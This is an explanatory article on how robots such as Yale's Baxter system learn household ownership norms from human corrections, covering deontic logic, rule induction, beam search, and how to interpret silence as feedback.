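# How robots learn general social norms from a few human corrections

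## Social norms and the problem of teaching them to a robot

Norm learning is the area of robotics that studies how robots can learn the social rules of the people they work among. People sometimes state these rules outright, but more often they correct the robot, by word or action, when it does something wrong, starts to, or fails to act when it should. A correction usually concerns one action on one object, but the robot needs a rule it can also apply to other objects.

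Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of a house-cleaning robot that reaches for a mug nobody seems to be using, to take it to the sink. Someone interrupts: "Don't, that's Casey's!" A human helper would leave the mug alone and would probably be careful with Casey's other things too. The robot has only the remark and the mug to go on, and has to work out whether the remark also applies to Casey's plate, to other people's mugs, or to wiping the table underneath.

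Nobody could write a complete list of what the robot may do to each object, even though such a list would avoid the guesswork. Tan and colleagues describe a trash-collecting robot that should throw out an empty soda can but keep an unopened one and a cherished photograph. In a home with 500 objects, a robot with ten possible actions would need a list of 5,000 entries, and someone would have to revise it whenever anybody opened a can.

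A list of rules would be shorter than a list of objects, but people are not good at producing rules on demand. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. They averaged between 3.7 and 7.4 rules per scene, with about 1.5 fewer for prohibitions than for things one should do. They may have known more rules than they could type in a minute. When 100 people were instead shown candidate rules one at a time and asked whether each applied to the scene, agreement was much higher, although still weaker for prohibitions. People seem to recognise a rule more easily than they recall it. This is a decent argument for teaching by correction, because a person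 only has to notice when the robot reaches for Casey's mug, rather than think of the mug in advance.

A manufacturer cannot program all the rules into a robot in advance, because many of them are local. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LUDIUS*, a set of simulated tests for household robots, that norms can belong to a country, a community or a single family. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot starting work in a care home, where unwritten expectations govern where to walk, when someone may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) add in *Reading the Room* that norms change quickly and are often arbitrary, and that communities seldom spell them out in full. A language model's training text contains a great deal about general manners but does not cover the rules of a particular household.

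### What a norm is

A norm is a general rule about what is forbidden, permitted or required in some kind of situation. "Don't pick up other people's things" is a norm, but "Don't pick up this mug" is not, because it concerns a single object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives a similar definition and explains that a newcomer to any community must see that a rule applies to some behaviour and then infer what the rule is. The robot with the mug must do the same.

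Malle and colleagues break a norm into parts, which makes it easier to see what a robot might get wrong. Their definition has five:

- a community, such as the people in one household;
- a context, such as tidying up after dinner;
- an action, such as picking something up;
- a demand to do or not do the action, with some degree of force;
- a prevalence, meaning how far the community actually complies.

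Social norms depend heavily on context. Malle and colleagues took the ten most common prohibitions for each of their eight scenes, 80 in all, and found that 37 appeared in only one scene. Of the 80 most common things people are supposed to do, 70 appeared in only one scene. A robot that learns a rule in the bathroom therefore has little reason to assume it applies in the restaurant.

A norm differs from a shared taste in that people demand it of each other. Malle and colleagues note that plenty of people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do the same, but they do require each other to queue for coffee. The remark about the mug could express either a norm or a taste. The household may expect everyone to leave other people's belongings alone, or Casey may just be fussy about this mug.

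The word "norm" also has two senses that are easily confused. A descriptive norm is a regularity in what people do. A prescriptive norm, which psychologists often call injunctive, is what people believe one ought to do. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, illustrate the difference with the sentences "People never eat on the bus" and "You should not eat on the bus." The first is a factual claim that an observer could check by riding the bus, while the second is a demand, which passengers' behavior cannot show to be false.

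Under Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm exists only if enough people demand the behaviour and enough follow the rule. Olson and Forbus object that what people do can differ from what they approve of. Cheating, for example, is common, yet few people would call it permissible. Their system therefore records how often people do something separately from whether people approve of it.

Philosophers have also described cases where behavior alone does not reveal whether a norm exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a widespread habit that does not depend on what anyone expects of others. It also cites a study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who, when starving, hunted alone to avoid having to share a kill. An observer would have seen almost no sharing, although a norm of sharing explained much of what the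 Ik were doing. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains such cases by proposing that people comply with a norm when they believe both that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to.

Olson and Forbus's separation is the safer choice for a robot. The norms it needs are prescriptive, and watching people is a poor way to learn them, especially prohibitions. Malle and colleagues observe that a well-behaved community commits few violations, so an observer rarely sees one. If nobody in the house ever throws away Casey's photographs, that could be because doing so is forbidden or because nobody has wanted to. Seeing an act does not always reveal the norm either. Olson and Forbus describe a child on a first visit to a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone reacting. The visitor still cannot tell whether throwing shells is expected there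 or merely tolerated.

An objection is better evidence because it shows directly that someone disapproves, but objections vary a lot in what else they show. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the broken rule. "Don't, that's Casey's!" is unusually informative because it gives a reason.

### Forbidden, permitted and required

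Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about duty and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a traditional scheme in which one notion is enough to define the others. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p", where p is a statement such as "the robot locks the front door". Then:

- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: O(not p);
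- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: not O(not p);
- p is optional when neither p nor its opposite is obligatory.

Every action then falls into exactly one of three classes. In one household, locking the front door at night might be obligatory, throwing out Casey's photographs forbidden, and vacuuming before lunch optional. Obligatory and optional actions are both permitted, so the robot may lock the door and may vacuum before lunch, but it is required only to lock the door.

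The step from "required" to "permitted" assumes that obligations never conflict. In symbols, the step is "if O(p), then not O(not p)". This holds for one person with consistent wishes but may fail for two people, for instance if Alexis tells the robot to clear the table and Blake tells it to leave everything where it is. Logicians dispute the principle for this sort of reason, and Tan and colleagues list conflicts between norms among the problems that their system leaves open.

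What is necessary always happens, but people can and do neglect their obligations and do what is forbidden. The robot's arm can lift Casey's mug, so the robot cannot discover the norm against it by testing what it is able to do. Likewise, in Li and colleagues' simulated communities, a forbidden move works like any other, and a public sign of disapproval appears only afterwards.

Prohibitions and requirements also guide action differently. As Malle and colleagues put it, a requirement tells an agent what to do, while a prohibition only removes an option, and there is no end to the number of possible prohibitions. They also cite proposals to treat the demand as a matter of degree, on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest requirement. Tan and colleagues chose something simpler. Their rules only forbid, a rule has no degrees of severity,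 and whatever no rule forbids counts as allowed. (That last default is one of the two closure principles, the possible policies for cases that no rule mentions.)

### A norm in a form that a robot can apply

Take the norm "do not throw away anything that belongs to somebody". In the notation that Tan and colleagues developed at Yale University, it becomes:

```
forbid trash if ownedBy any
```

Here `trash` is the action, and its implicit object is whatever the robot is considering throwing away. The word `any` stands for any person or other agent the system knows about.

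`ownedBy` is a predicate, a property or relation that is true or false of an object. For example, "is red" is true of a ripe tomato and false of a lemon. The Yale system also has predicates for an object's colour, the area it is in, and other relations that a robot's sensors can readily detect.

The whole line is an if-then rule, of the same kind as "if it is raining, take an umbrella". Its longer form, in the logic programming language Prolog, shows the parts more clearly:

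```
forbid(trash, O) :- ownedBy(O, A), isAgent(A)
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". For any object O and any A, if A owns O and A is an agent, then throwing O away is forbidden. Because O and A are variables, this one line applies to Casey's mug, Blake's pencil and a lamp that somebody will buy next week.

A rule like this can only draw distinctions that the robot has predicates for. Suppose two soda cans belong to nobody, and one is unopened. The rule above treats them alike. To distinguish them correctly, the robot would need a predicate for "unopened" and a way to detect it. Without that predicate, it could receive any number of corrections about soda cans and still not form the rule people have in mind.

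To learn a rule from examples, a robot needs both positive and negative ones. Someone teaching a child the word "dog" might point to a poodle as a positive example and a cat as a negative one. The Yale system learns prohibitions, so its labels may seem reversed. A positive example is a forbidden object, and a negative example is an allowed one. When the robot is learning what not to throw away, Casey's photograph is a positive example and the empty can is a negative one.

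A rule covers an object if it forbids the action on that object. The rule `forbid trash if ownedBy any` correctly covers the photograph but not the ownerless can. A rule against throwing anything away would cover both, wrongly protecting the can.

So far the robot has known who owns what, but in practice it often has to guess. The Yale system represents these guesses as probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain is expressing how confident one should be that it will rain, not how heavily it will rain. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the system knows of only one person, Alexis, and is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis. The rule then covers the wallet to degree 0.75.

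The user sets a threshold for obedience. If someone tells the robot to clear the workspace, it leaves the wallet alone when its 0.75 confidence that the wallet is Alexis's is above the threshold, and throws the wallet away otherwise. A threshold of 0.6 would save the wallet. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would discard it despite judging it three times as likely to be Alexis's as not. The 0.75 measures only how sure the robot is about the owner, so the user has to account for how bad a mistake would be when choosing the threshold. That severity is closer to what Malle and colleagues mean by the force of a norm.

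### Where the research comes from

The oldest source is the logic of norms. Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing duty with necessity by the tenth century, and European logicians took up the comparison before the fourteenth. Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of norms in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work established deontic logic as a field. These logics provide ways to represent norms and reason with them, but Scheutz and Little observe in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that they provide no method for learning the norms.

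Rule induction is a machine learning method that searches for general rules, built from predicates, that sort given examples correctly. Researchers developed it for purposes other than teaching robots social norms, and by the 1990s it was an established technique, mostly for expert domains with large, fixed collections of data. A household robot, by contrast, gets its examples one at a time, from people who want to give as few as possible.

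Meanwhile, researchers in legal computing, multi-agent systems and social robotics had built systems that reason with norms, some of them on physical robots. A few groups had also begun to work on learning norms. One had applied rule induction to the problem in 2011, but its method did not estimate the social facts that the rules depend on, such as who owns what.

Tan and colleagues combined these lines of work in a system that they ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot. They say nobody had previously applied norm learning to ownership, or used it in the changing and uncertain settings that social robots face. Ownership suits the purpose because it relates a person to a thing and also creates norms about that thing. It is also harder to detect than colour, because a mug may carry no sign of who owns it. Their version of ownership is much simpler than the everyday concept. The system learns norms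 only for the robot's own actions, and it cannot represent borrowing, so it could not learn that Blake may use Casey's mug until Friday.

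## What a single correction says

The Yale robot does not need a general rule in order to obey a correction. It can simply record that one action on one object is allowed or forbidden. Tan and colleagues call this record an object-specific permission, and it takes one of two forms:

```
allow(action, object)
forbid(action, object)
```

When someone stops the robot from taking Casey's mug, the robot records `forbid(pickUp, mug)`. Such a record is called a "permission" even when it forbids something. The robot keeps its permissions in a database, updates it whenever a person gives a new one, and checks it before acting. It will therefore leave the mug alone afterwards, even if it never works out why it shouldn't take it.

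The system induces general rules from the records, which also hold the exceptions to those rules. Tan and colleagues imagine a robot that may handle all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil. A household is unlikely to want a general rule about that pencil, so the record `forbid(pickUp, pencil)` is enough.

An example should influence how the robot treats other objects and an exception should not, but both look the same in the database. A robot that mistakes the pencil for an example might stop touching pencils altogether, and one that mistakes the mug for an exception will still take Casey's plate. The person who gave the correction knows which they meant, but the robot often has only their words to interpret.

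### Three messages in one remark

Tan and colleagues find three pieces of information in "Don't, that's Casey's!":

- an ownership claim: the mug belongs to Casey;
- an object-specific permission: the robot should not pick up the mug;
- a norm: the robot should not pick up the mug *because* it belongs to Casey.

The ownership claim and the norm together imply the ban on the mug, but the ban and the ownership claim do not imply the norm. Casey's mug could be off limits for an unrelated reason, such as being full of hot tea. The robot can generalise if it knows that the mug is off limits because it belongs to Casey, but the speaker leaves that link unsaid and expects the listener to infer it. Even after inferring it, the robot does not know whether the norm protects only Casey's things or everybody's.

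Other remarks contain only some of these messages. All but the first row below are also examples from Tan and colleagues, sorted here by what a listener could take from them:

| Remark | Fact about the object | Ban on this object | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't, that's Casey's!" | Casey owns it | yes | implied |
| "Don't throw this wallet away." | none | yes | none |
| "This is my desk." | the speaker owns it | none | none |
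| "Don't touch that wallet, it's dirty." | it is dirty | yes | implied |
| "Don't touch dirty things." | none | none | stated |

"Don't throw this wallet away" gives the robot an example but doesn't indicate which property of the wallet matters. "This is my desk" doesn't forbid anything, but a robot that already has a rule against moving people's belongings can now apply it to the desk. Like "that's Casey's," "it's dirty" identifies the predicate the rule needs, if the robot has a predicate for dirt.

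In a demonstration on the Baxter robot, a user called out "No Baxter, that's mine!" as the robot tried to throw away a red object. The system extracted all three messages from the reprimand. It then finished clearing the workspace without touching the other red objects, having correctly inferred that they belonged to the same user.

### Corrections that are hard to record

Some corrections give no reason. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines the least informative kind, an emergency stop, where the robot learns only whether the supervisor has stepped in. To turn a stop into a record, the Yale robot would have to decide which action and which object the person minded. Perhaps the mug was Casey's, or perhaps the robot's elbow was about to hit a lamp. The paper does not assume that avoiding stops is enough to identify the right behaviour, which seems wise because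 a robot could avoid every stop by never moving.

A person may also step in for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled. The person's action scored higher than the robot's on a reference measure of action quality in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The tasks tested movement, not social norms, so these percentages do not apply to Casey's mug. Still, the results suggest that a robot should not take every intervention as proof that it was doing something forbidden.

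A correction may apply only for a limited time. Tan and colleagues note that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may really mean "while I'm using it". A record such as `forbid(pickUp, laptop)` cannot include a time limit, so the robot would still avoid the laptop after its owner had finished using it. If the owner later says that the robot can move it, the new permission contradicts the earlier prohibition, even though the owner has been consistent. The system's general rules cannot express time limits either.

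It can also be unclear which action a ban covers. The robot has to pick an object up before it can collect it or throw it away, so `forbid(pickUp, photograph)` in effect rules out all three. `forbid(trash, photograph)` would still let the robot lift the photograph and dust underneath. Someone who shouts "Don't!" as the gripper closes on the photograph could mean either. The simulated tests at Yale avoided this ambiguity because each correction supplied the true permission, including the name of the action.

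Finally, neither form of the record includes who gave it, so if Casey forbids something that Blake allows, the records offer no reason to prefer one person over the other. When two people claim the same object, the system stores it as jointly owned. In the Baxter demonstration, a second user asked the robot to throw away an object that it believed the first user owned, and it refused. The second user then claimed to be the sole owner and asked again. The robot threw the object away, and nothing in the exchange would have prevented this if the user had been lying.

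### When nobody objects

Most of what a household robot does will draw no comment, so the robot has to decide how to interpret silence. Tan and colleagues tested their system on tasks such as throwing away 20 simulated blocks, except those that a norm protected. Whenever the system wrongly acted or wrongly held back, it was told whether the action was permitted. When it received no correction, it assumed that its prediction was right and stored it as an example. It averaged a little over six mistakes per run, so for roughly two-thirds of the blocks, its examples came from uncorrected predictions.

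Treating silence as approval was sound in the simulation because the simulated teacher never missed a mistake. Philosophers have tried to say when silence means agreement among people. Edward's *Unintentional Consent* discusses A. John Simmons's example of a chairman who announces a compulsory meeting and asks the board, "Any objections?" Simmons counts the board's silence as consent only if, among other things, there is a reasonable period in which objections are invited or appropriate, and a reasonably easy way to object. A resident who is watching the robot, understands what it is about to do and can stop it with a word is in much the same position as a board that meets these conditions.

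Edward then imagines a board member who was daydreaming and missed the question. Edward argues that this person may still have consented, because they were responsible for paying attention. That may be right about who has to attend the meeting, but the robot needs to know what people actually think, and the silence of a daydreamer or of a resident who is at work is no evidence of that.

If the robot takes the lack of an objection as approval even when nobody is home, it will count its own mistakes as evidence that it acted correctly. Suppose it mistakes an unopened soda can for rubbish and throws it out while everyone is away. Nobody objects, so it stores `allow(trash, can)`. Later someone stops it from throwing out another unopened can. The robot now looks for a rule that covers the second can but not the objects it believes it may throw out. The correct rule covers both cans, so the false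 record counts against it. Each further mistake that nobody sees can add another false record.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, offer a way to work out how much silence is worth. Let μ⁺ be the chance that a person says nothing after an action they think is right, μ⁻ the chance that they say nothing after one they think is wrong, and ε the chance that they misjudge the action. Then:

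- P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The table shows what the robot should believe after various people stay silent, assuming it starts with even odds that its action was right and ε is 0.2.

| The person | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects to mistakes but rarely praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 74% |
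| praises good actions but rarely objects | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% |
| usually does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| is out of the house | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The Yale system in effect puts this chance at 100%. It needs a person like the one in the first row, but Loftin and colleagues found few such people when they had participants train a virtual agent by rewarding or punishing its actions. In 125 of 227 sessions, participants usually responded to correct actions but let most wrong ones pass, so silence was a sign of error. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and to neither in three. In only six sessions did they usually respond to wrong actions and let most correct ones pass, as the Yale system assumes.

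A household would probably look better than this. Many of the participants were amateur dog trainers, who are used to rewarding good behaviour, whereas someone who just wants the kitchen tidied is unlikely to praise the robot for every plate. Still, a robot can learn a person's habits instead of assuming them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right, the robot can check how often the person stayed silent after right and wrong actions. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested a learner that does this in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. It reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that assumed people usually respond to both right and wrong actions.

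The meaning of a person's silence can also change over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes trainers gradually withdrawing praise for an action as the learner adopts it, so silence that once suggested a mistake may later suggest success. Other people stay silent because they are patient. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced supervisor described giving the robot time to explore before stepping in. Novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, but a robot carrying off the wrong person's mug gives no such sign.

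Even an explicit yes can be weak evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also thinks that reviewing them can become a habit.

### How a robot's competence changes the corrections it gets

Whether a person steps in also depends on what they expect the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* (2025) models people as taking over when they predict that the robot may fail. If this is right, a robot's past performance should affect the corrections it receives.

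Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could push the arm elsewhere at any point. The robot's planned movements would succeed 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% for the other half. The researchers also divided participants by how the arm moved, making six groups of ten. The arm either took a short, efficient path, exaggerated its path to make the destination obvious early (which they call "legible" motion), or headed misleadingly towards other holes first. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

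People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. With legible motion, 16% of the planned path remained when people corrected the competent robot, compared with 4% for the incompetent one. With efficient motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Their analysis treats about 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

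People also corrected the competent robot more often when it was about to succeed, in 9.8% of such trials compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. These made up about a quarter (around 140) of the 539 corrections the competent robot received. They did little harm in the experiment because the person still guided the shape towards the right hole. A mistaken "Don't!" would do more harm to a robot learning norms, because it would give the robot a false example of a forbidden object.

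The results on missed corrections are harder to use because two of the figures are probably swapped. Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent one's. But the incompetent robot was heading for failure in 1,440 trials, and people corrected it 1,411 times in all. If people had missed 11.3% of its failures, the total would be about 1,290, even counting unnecessary corrections, whereas missing 2.8% would give about 1,410. So people probably overlooked a larger share of the competent robot's failures.

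The same swap seems to affect the share of uncorrected trials that were failures, reported as 7.1% for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one. The researchers' advice to be warier of silence towards a competent robot is therefore shaky, because it rests on that comparison. The difference also stopped being statistically significant once they left out each person's first four trials. Whichever labels are right, silence was good evidence in this experiment that the robot had succeeded, since at most about one in 14 uncorrected trials was a failure. But these were paid participants watching a single robot, and anyone could see which hole was right. A guest who watches a robot take Casey's mug may stay silent because they don't know whose it is.

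The timing result matters for norms too, because if people stop a competent robot early, they will often stop it while it is still picking something up, even when they object to where the object is going. The robot may then record a ban on `pickUp` when the person only objected to `trash`. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the moment of a correction, combined with the direction of the first push, did help a robot quickly infer where the person wanted its arm to go, but timing added little when the robot needed to learn the exact requirements of the task.

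In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) treat a correction more cautiously. Using 876 corrections from the 2025 experiment, they assumed only that the person preferred the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned, and that the person thought the robot's behaviour had been getting worse just before they stepped in. Neither assumption requires the person's own movement to be ideal. A robot that learns norms could similarly store "Don't!" as strong but fallible evidence about the mug, and weigh silence according to who was watching.

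## From forbidden and allowed objects to a general rule

Once a robot has stored a few prohibitions and permissions, it can look for rules that separate the forbidden objects from the allowed ones. The standard method is separate-and-conquer learning. The learner finds a rule that covers some forbidden objects and no allowed ones, sets aside the objects that rule covers, and repeats the process on the remaining forbidden objects until all of them are covered.

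The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) illustrates the method with ProbFOIL, a rule learner that can also handle probabilities. ProbFOIL learns what a grandparent is from four examples, in which Abe and Jacqueline are each a grandparent of Lisa and Bart, and a list of who is whose father or mother. It starts from the most general rule, that everybody is everybody's grandparent, and adds conditions. One rule it reaches is "X is Z's grandparent if X is the mother of Z's mother". This covers Jacqueline's two grandchildren and no false pairs, so ProbFOIL keeps it. It then starts again from the most general rule to cover Abe's grandchildren and finds "X is Z's grandparent if X is the father of Z's father".

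Similarly, it can take several rules to explain a household's prohibitions. Suppose someone tells the robot not to pick up Casey's mug, Casey's plate, a hot pan or a hot iron. No single property explains all four prohibitions, but the robot can learn one rule for Casey's things and another for hot things.

### Learning as the corrections arrive

A robot that learns from people has to update its rules after each correction, and Tan and colleagues want to avoid drastic changes when it does. Rerunning the standard method every time could cause such changes, because each rule depends on which cases the earlier rules didn't cover. A single new permission might eliminate the first rule on the list and change all the others. A remark about a sponge might then change how the robot treats hot pans, and the household would find its behavior hard to predict.

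The Yale system therefore keeps the rules it has and repairs them. When someone forbids an action that the rules would have allowed, a procedure called Algorithm 1 looks for a rule to add. (Other procedures narrow the rules when someone allows an action, and handle rules that people state outright.)

The system tries to induce new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with its current rules. An unexpected "Don't!" might mean that a rule is missing or that the robot is wrong about who owns the object. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh these explanations, so they chose the 10% limit as a rule of thumb. One conflict exceeds the limit when the robot has been given fewer than ten permissions, but after 20 permissions it takes three.

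### Algorithm 1

For picking things up, the algorithm amounts to this:

```
start with: forbid pickUp (no conditions)

among versions with added conditions that
still cover the newly forbidden object,
find the one that covers allowed objects least

if its score is below the threshold:
    merge it into the rule set
```

It has four inputs: the current rules, the stored examples, the newly forbidden object and the threshold.

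Learning starts with the empty rule. It has no conditions, so it applies to every object and means "never pick anything up". It covers the new object, but it also covers everything the robot is allowed to pick up. Adding a condition, such as "if it is red", narrows the rule.

A candidate's score is its total false positive value, which is the extent to which it covers allowed objects, summed over the stored examples. Covering one allowed object with certainty adds 1 to the score, and lower scores are better. Covering additional forbidden objects does not improve the score, so a rule that covers only the new object can score as well as one that explains ten earlier prohibitions.

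The algorithm uses beam search to look for a low-scoring rule. It starts with an empty rule, adds each possible condition separately, scores the resulting rules and keeps the best few. It then extends each of these with every possible second condition, keeps the best few again, and so on. The number of rules it keeps at each step is called the beam width. If there are 20 possible conditions and a rule can have up to three, trying every combination would mean scoring 1,350 rules. With a beam width of three, the algorithm scores at most 131.

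A beam of width one would need only 57, but it can miss the right rule. A household might forbid Casey's things in the bedroom but allow them elsewhere, and allow other people's things in the bedroom. The conditions "Casey's" and "in the bedroom" each cover many allowed objects when used alone. If the newly forbidden object happens to be blue, "is blue" might score better than either, and a search that kept only the best condition would drop the two it needed. A wider beam can keep all three long enough to combine the right two. *Inducing Probabilistic Relational Rules from Probabilistic Examples* (De Raedt, Dries and colleagues, 2015) uses beam search for this reason. Its learner, ProbFOIL+, is a successor to ProbFOIL and one of the models for the Yale algorithms.

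The Yale search also requires every candidate to cover the newly forbidden object. If that object is a red mug, "is blue" is never a candidate.

The system accepts the winning rule only if its score is strictly below a threshold. If no candidate scores low enough, the robot adds no rule and keeps only its record about the one object. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would reject any rule that fully covered even one allowed object, and with a threshold of 0 it would reject every rule, including a perfect one. Tan and colleagues do not give the threshold or beam width they used.

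Merging adds the winning rule to the rule set and removes any rule that has become redundant. If the robot already avoids Casey's things and then learns to avoid everybody's, merging removes the older rule because the new one already covers Casey's things.

### A mug, a bowl and a sponge

This example is invented and isn't one of the Yale tests. Someone tells the robot it may pick up a red sponge that nobody owns. Later, someone stops it from picking up Casey's red mug, and then Casey's blue bowl. The table shows how some candidate rules score after the correction about the mug, and whether they would also cover the bowl.

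| Forbid picking up… | Red mug (forbidden) | Blue bowl (forbidden later) | Red sponge (allowed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | covered | covered | covered | 1 |
| red things | covered | not covered | covered | 1 |
| Casey's red things | covered | not covered | not covered | 0 |
| Casey's things | covered | covered | not covered | 0 |
| anyone's things | covered | covered | not covered | 0 |

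The sponge counts against "red things", but three rules still tie at 0. If the robot chose "Casey's red things", it would take the bowl, and someone would have to correct it again. The search would then have to find a rule that covers the bowl. If it found "Casey's things", merging would remove the narrower rule. A robot that chose "Casey's things" from the start would leave the bowl alone without being told.

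ProbFOIL+ uses a score that would have helped here. It is based on precision, the share of the covered objects that really are forbidden, with an adjustment that makes it less sensitive to errors in the data:

(TP + m × P/(P + N)) / (TP + FP + m)

TP and FP are the numbers of forbidden and allowed objects that the rule covers, P and N are the numbers of forbidden and allowed objects in the data, and m sets the strength of the adjustment. A higher score is better. With all three objects in the data and m set to 1, "Casey's red things" scores 0.83 and "Casey's things" scores 0.89, because the broader rule also covers the forbidden bowl. "Anyone's things" also scores 0.89. To choose between the two rules that tie, the robot would need to be told whether something of Blake's is forbidden.

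### When the robot is unsure who owns what

Now suppose the robot is sure the sponge isn't Casey's but thinks there is a 20% chance that it belongs to Blake. "Anyone's things" covers the sponge to degree 0.2, so that rule's score rises to 0.2, while the score for "Casey's things" stays at 0. This breaks the tie, but the robot's doubt about the sponge is no evidence of whether the household minds about Blake's property. Doubts about who owns the allowed objects can never favour the broader rule, because an object is at least as likely to belong to somebody as to belong to Casey in particular.

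Small doubts about ownership also add up. If the robot has been told that 50 objects are allowed and assigns each a 5% chance of belonging to someone, the rule "anyone's things" scores 2.5, which is worse than a rule that clearly forbids two allowed objects. With a fixed threshold, the robot could reject the correct rule just because people had given it many permissions.

Tan and colleagues probably make a slip in explaining these fractional scores. They consider an object on which an action is forbidden and a rule that predicts this with 75% certainty. They give the rule a true positive value of 0.75, which makes sense, and a false positive value of 0.25. The second value doesn't fit their own definition, given earlier in the same paragraph, of a false positive as an allowed example misclassified as forbidden, because this example is forbidden.

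They cite De Raedt and colleagues for the idea, whose formulas give a different answer. Write p for the correct label, where 1 means forbidden and 0 means allowed, and q for the degree to which the rule covers the object. Then:

- the true positive part is the smaller of p and q;
- the false positive part is q − p, or 0 if that is negative;
- the false negative part is whatever the true positive part leaves of p.

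For the forbidden object, p is 1 and q is 0.75, so the false negative value is 0.25. For the sponge, p is 0 and q is 0.2, which gives the false positive value of 0.2 used above.

The difference affects what the robot learns. If the Yale software followed the wording literally, it would penalise a rule for each forbidden object the rule didn't cover. "Casey's red things" would then score 1 once the robot had been told about the bowl, and the scoring would favour broader rules after all. The pseudocode doesn't settle the question, because it names the scoring function without defining it.

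De Raedt and colleagues' formulas also accept any value of p between 0 and 1, whereas each Yale record must be either `allow` or `forbid`. With a fractional label, a robot could treat silence more cautiously. Suppose it has learned enough about a person's habits to estimate a 74% chance that an uncorrected action was right. It could store the object with p = 0.26 instead of recording it as definitely allowed. A rule that fully covered the object would then incur a penalty of 0.74 rather than 1, so one unnoticed mistake would count less against the correct rule.

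### Before anyone has allowed anything

In the example, the robot heard about the sponge before the mug. If the mug comes first, the robot doesn't yet have any allowed objects that a rule could wrongly cover, so every rule that covers the mug scores 0, including "red things", "Casey's things" and the empty rule. Neither the pseudocode nor the text gives a second criterion for choosing between rules with the same score. Tan and colleagues also do not say whether the search can return the empty rule or has to add at least one condition. If it can, a single "Don't!" about a mug might teach the robot never to pick anything up.

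When every example is forbidden, all rules that cover any of them score 1. ProbFOIL+ breaks this tie in favour of the empty rule, because it starts with that rule as its current best and replaces it only when another scores strictly higher. This is unlikely to cause trouble for a program that starts with many forbidden and allowed examples, but a household robot may start with only one example.

An overly broad ban is also awkward to correct, because people notice a robot carrying off the wrong mug more easily than one standing still. The system has no reason to narrow the rule until somebody realises that the robot is wrongly holding back and tells it that it may pick up the sponge.

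One of the demonstrations on Baxter shows how a permission can narrow the possible rules. The robot knew who owned each block on the table. A user forbade it to pick up three blocks that had owners, then allowed it to pick up one that had none. The robot induced the rule that it should not pick up anything that belongs to someone, and it refused a request to pick up another owned block. The three prohibitions were also compatible with a rule against picking up anything at all, which only the permission ruled out. The refusal is a weak test of the induced rule, because the block belonged to the same user as the first forbidden one, and a rule about that user's property would have led to the same refusal.

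### The limits of the robot's vocabulary

Beam search can add only conditions that the robot's predicates can express. Suppose someone stops the robot from throwing out an unopened soda can, and its predicates can't distinguish this can from an empty one that it may throw out. Every candidate rule then covers both cans and scores at least 1. With a threshold of 1 or less, Algorithm 1 adds nothing. The robot will keep that can, because it has a record of the can, but will throw out the next unopened one.

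The robot may do more harm when it lacks the right predicate but has another that happens to fit. Suppose people object when it picks up hot pans, and it has no predicate for heat. If the hot pans have all been on the stove, "forbid picking up things on the stove" scores 0. The rule will seem to work until somebody puts a hot pan on the counter. The score does not distinguish this accidental match from the rule people had in mind.

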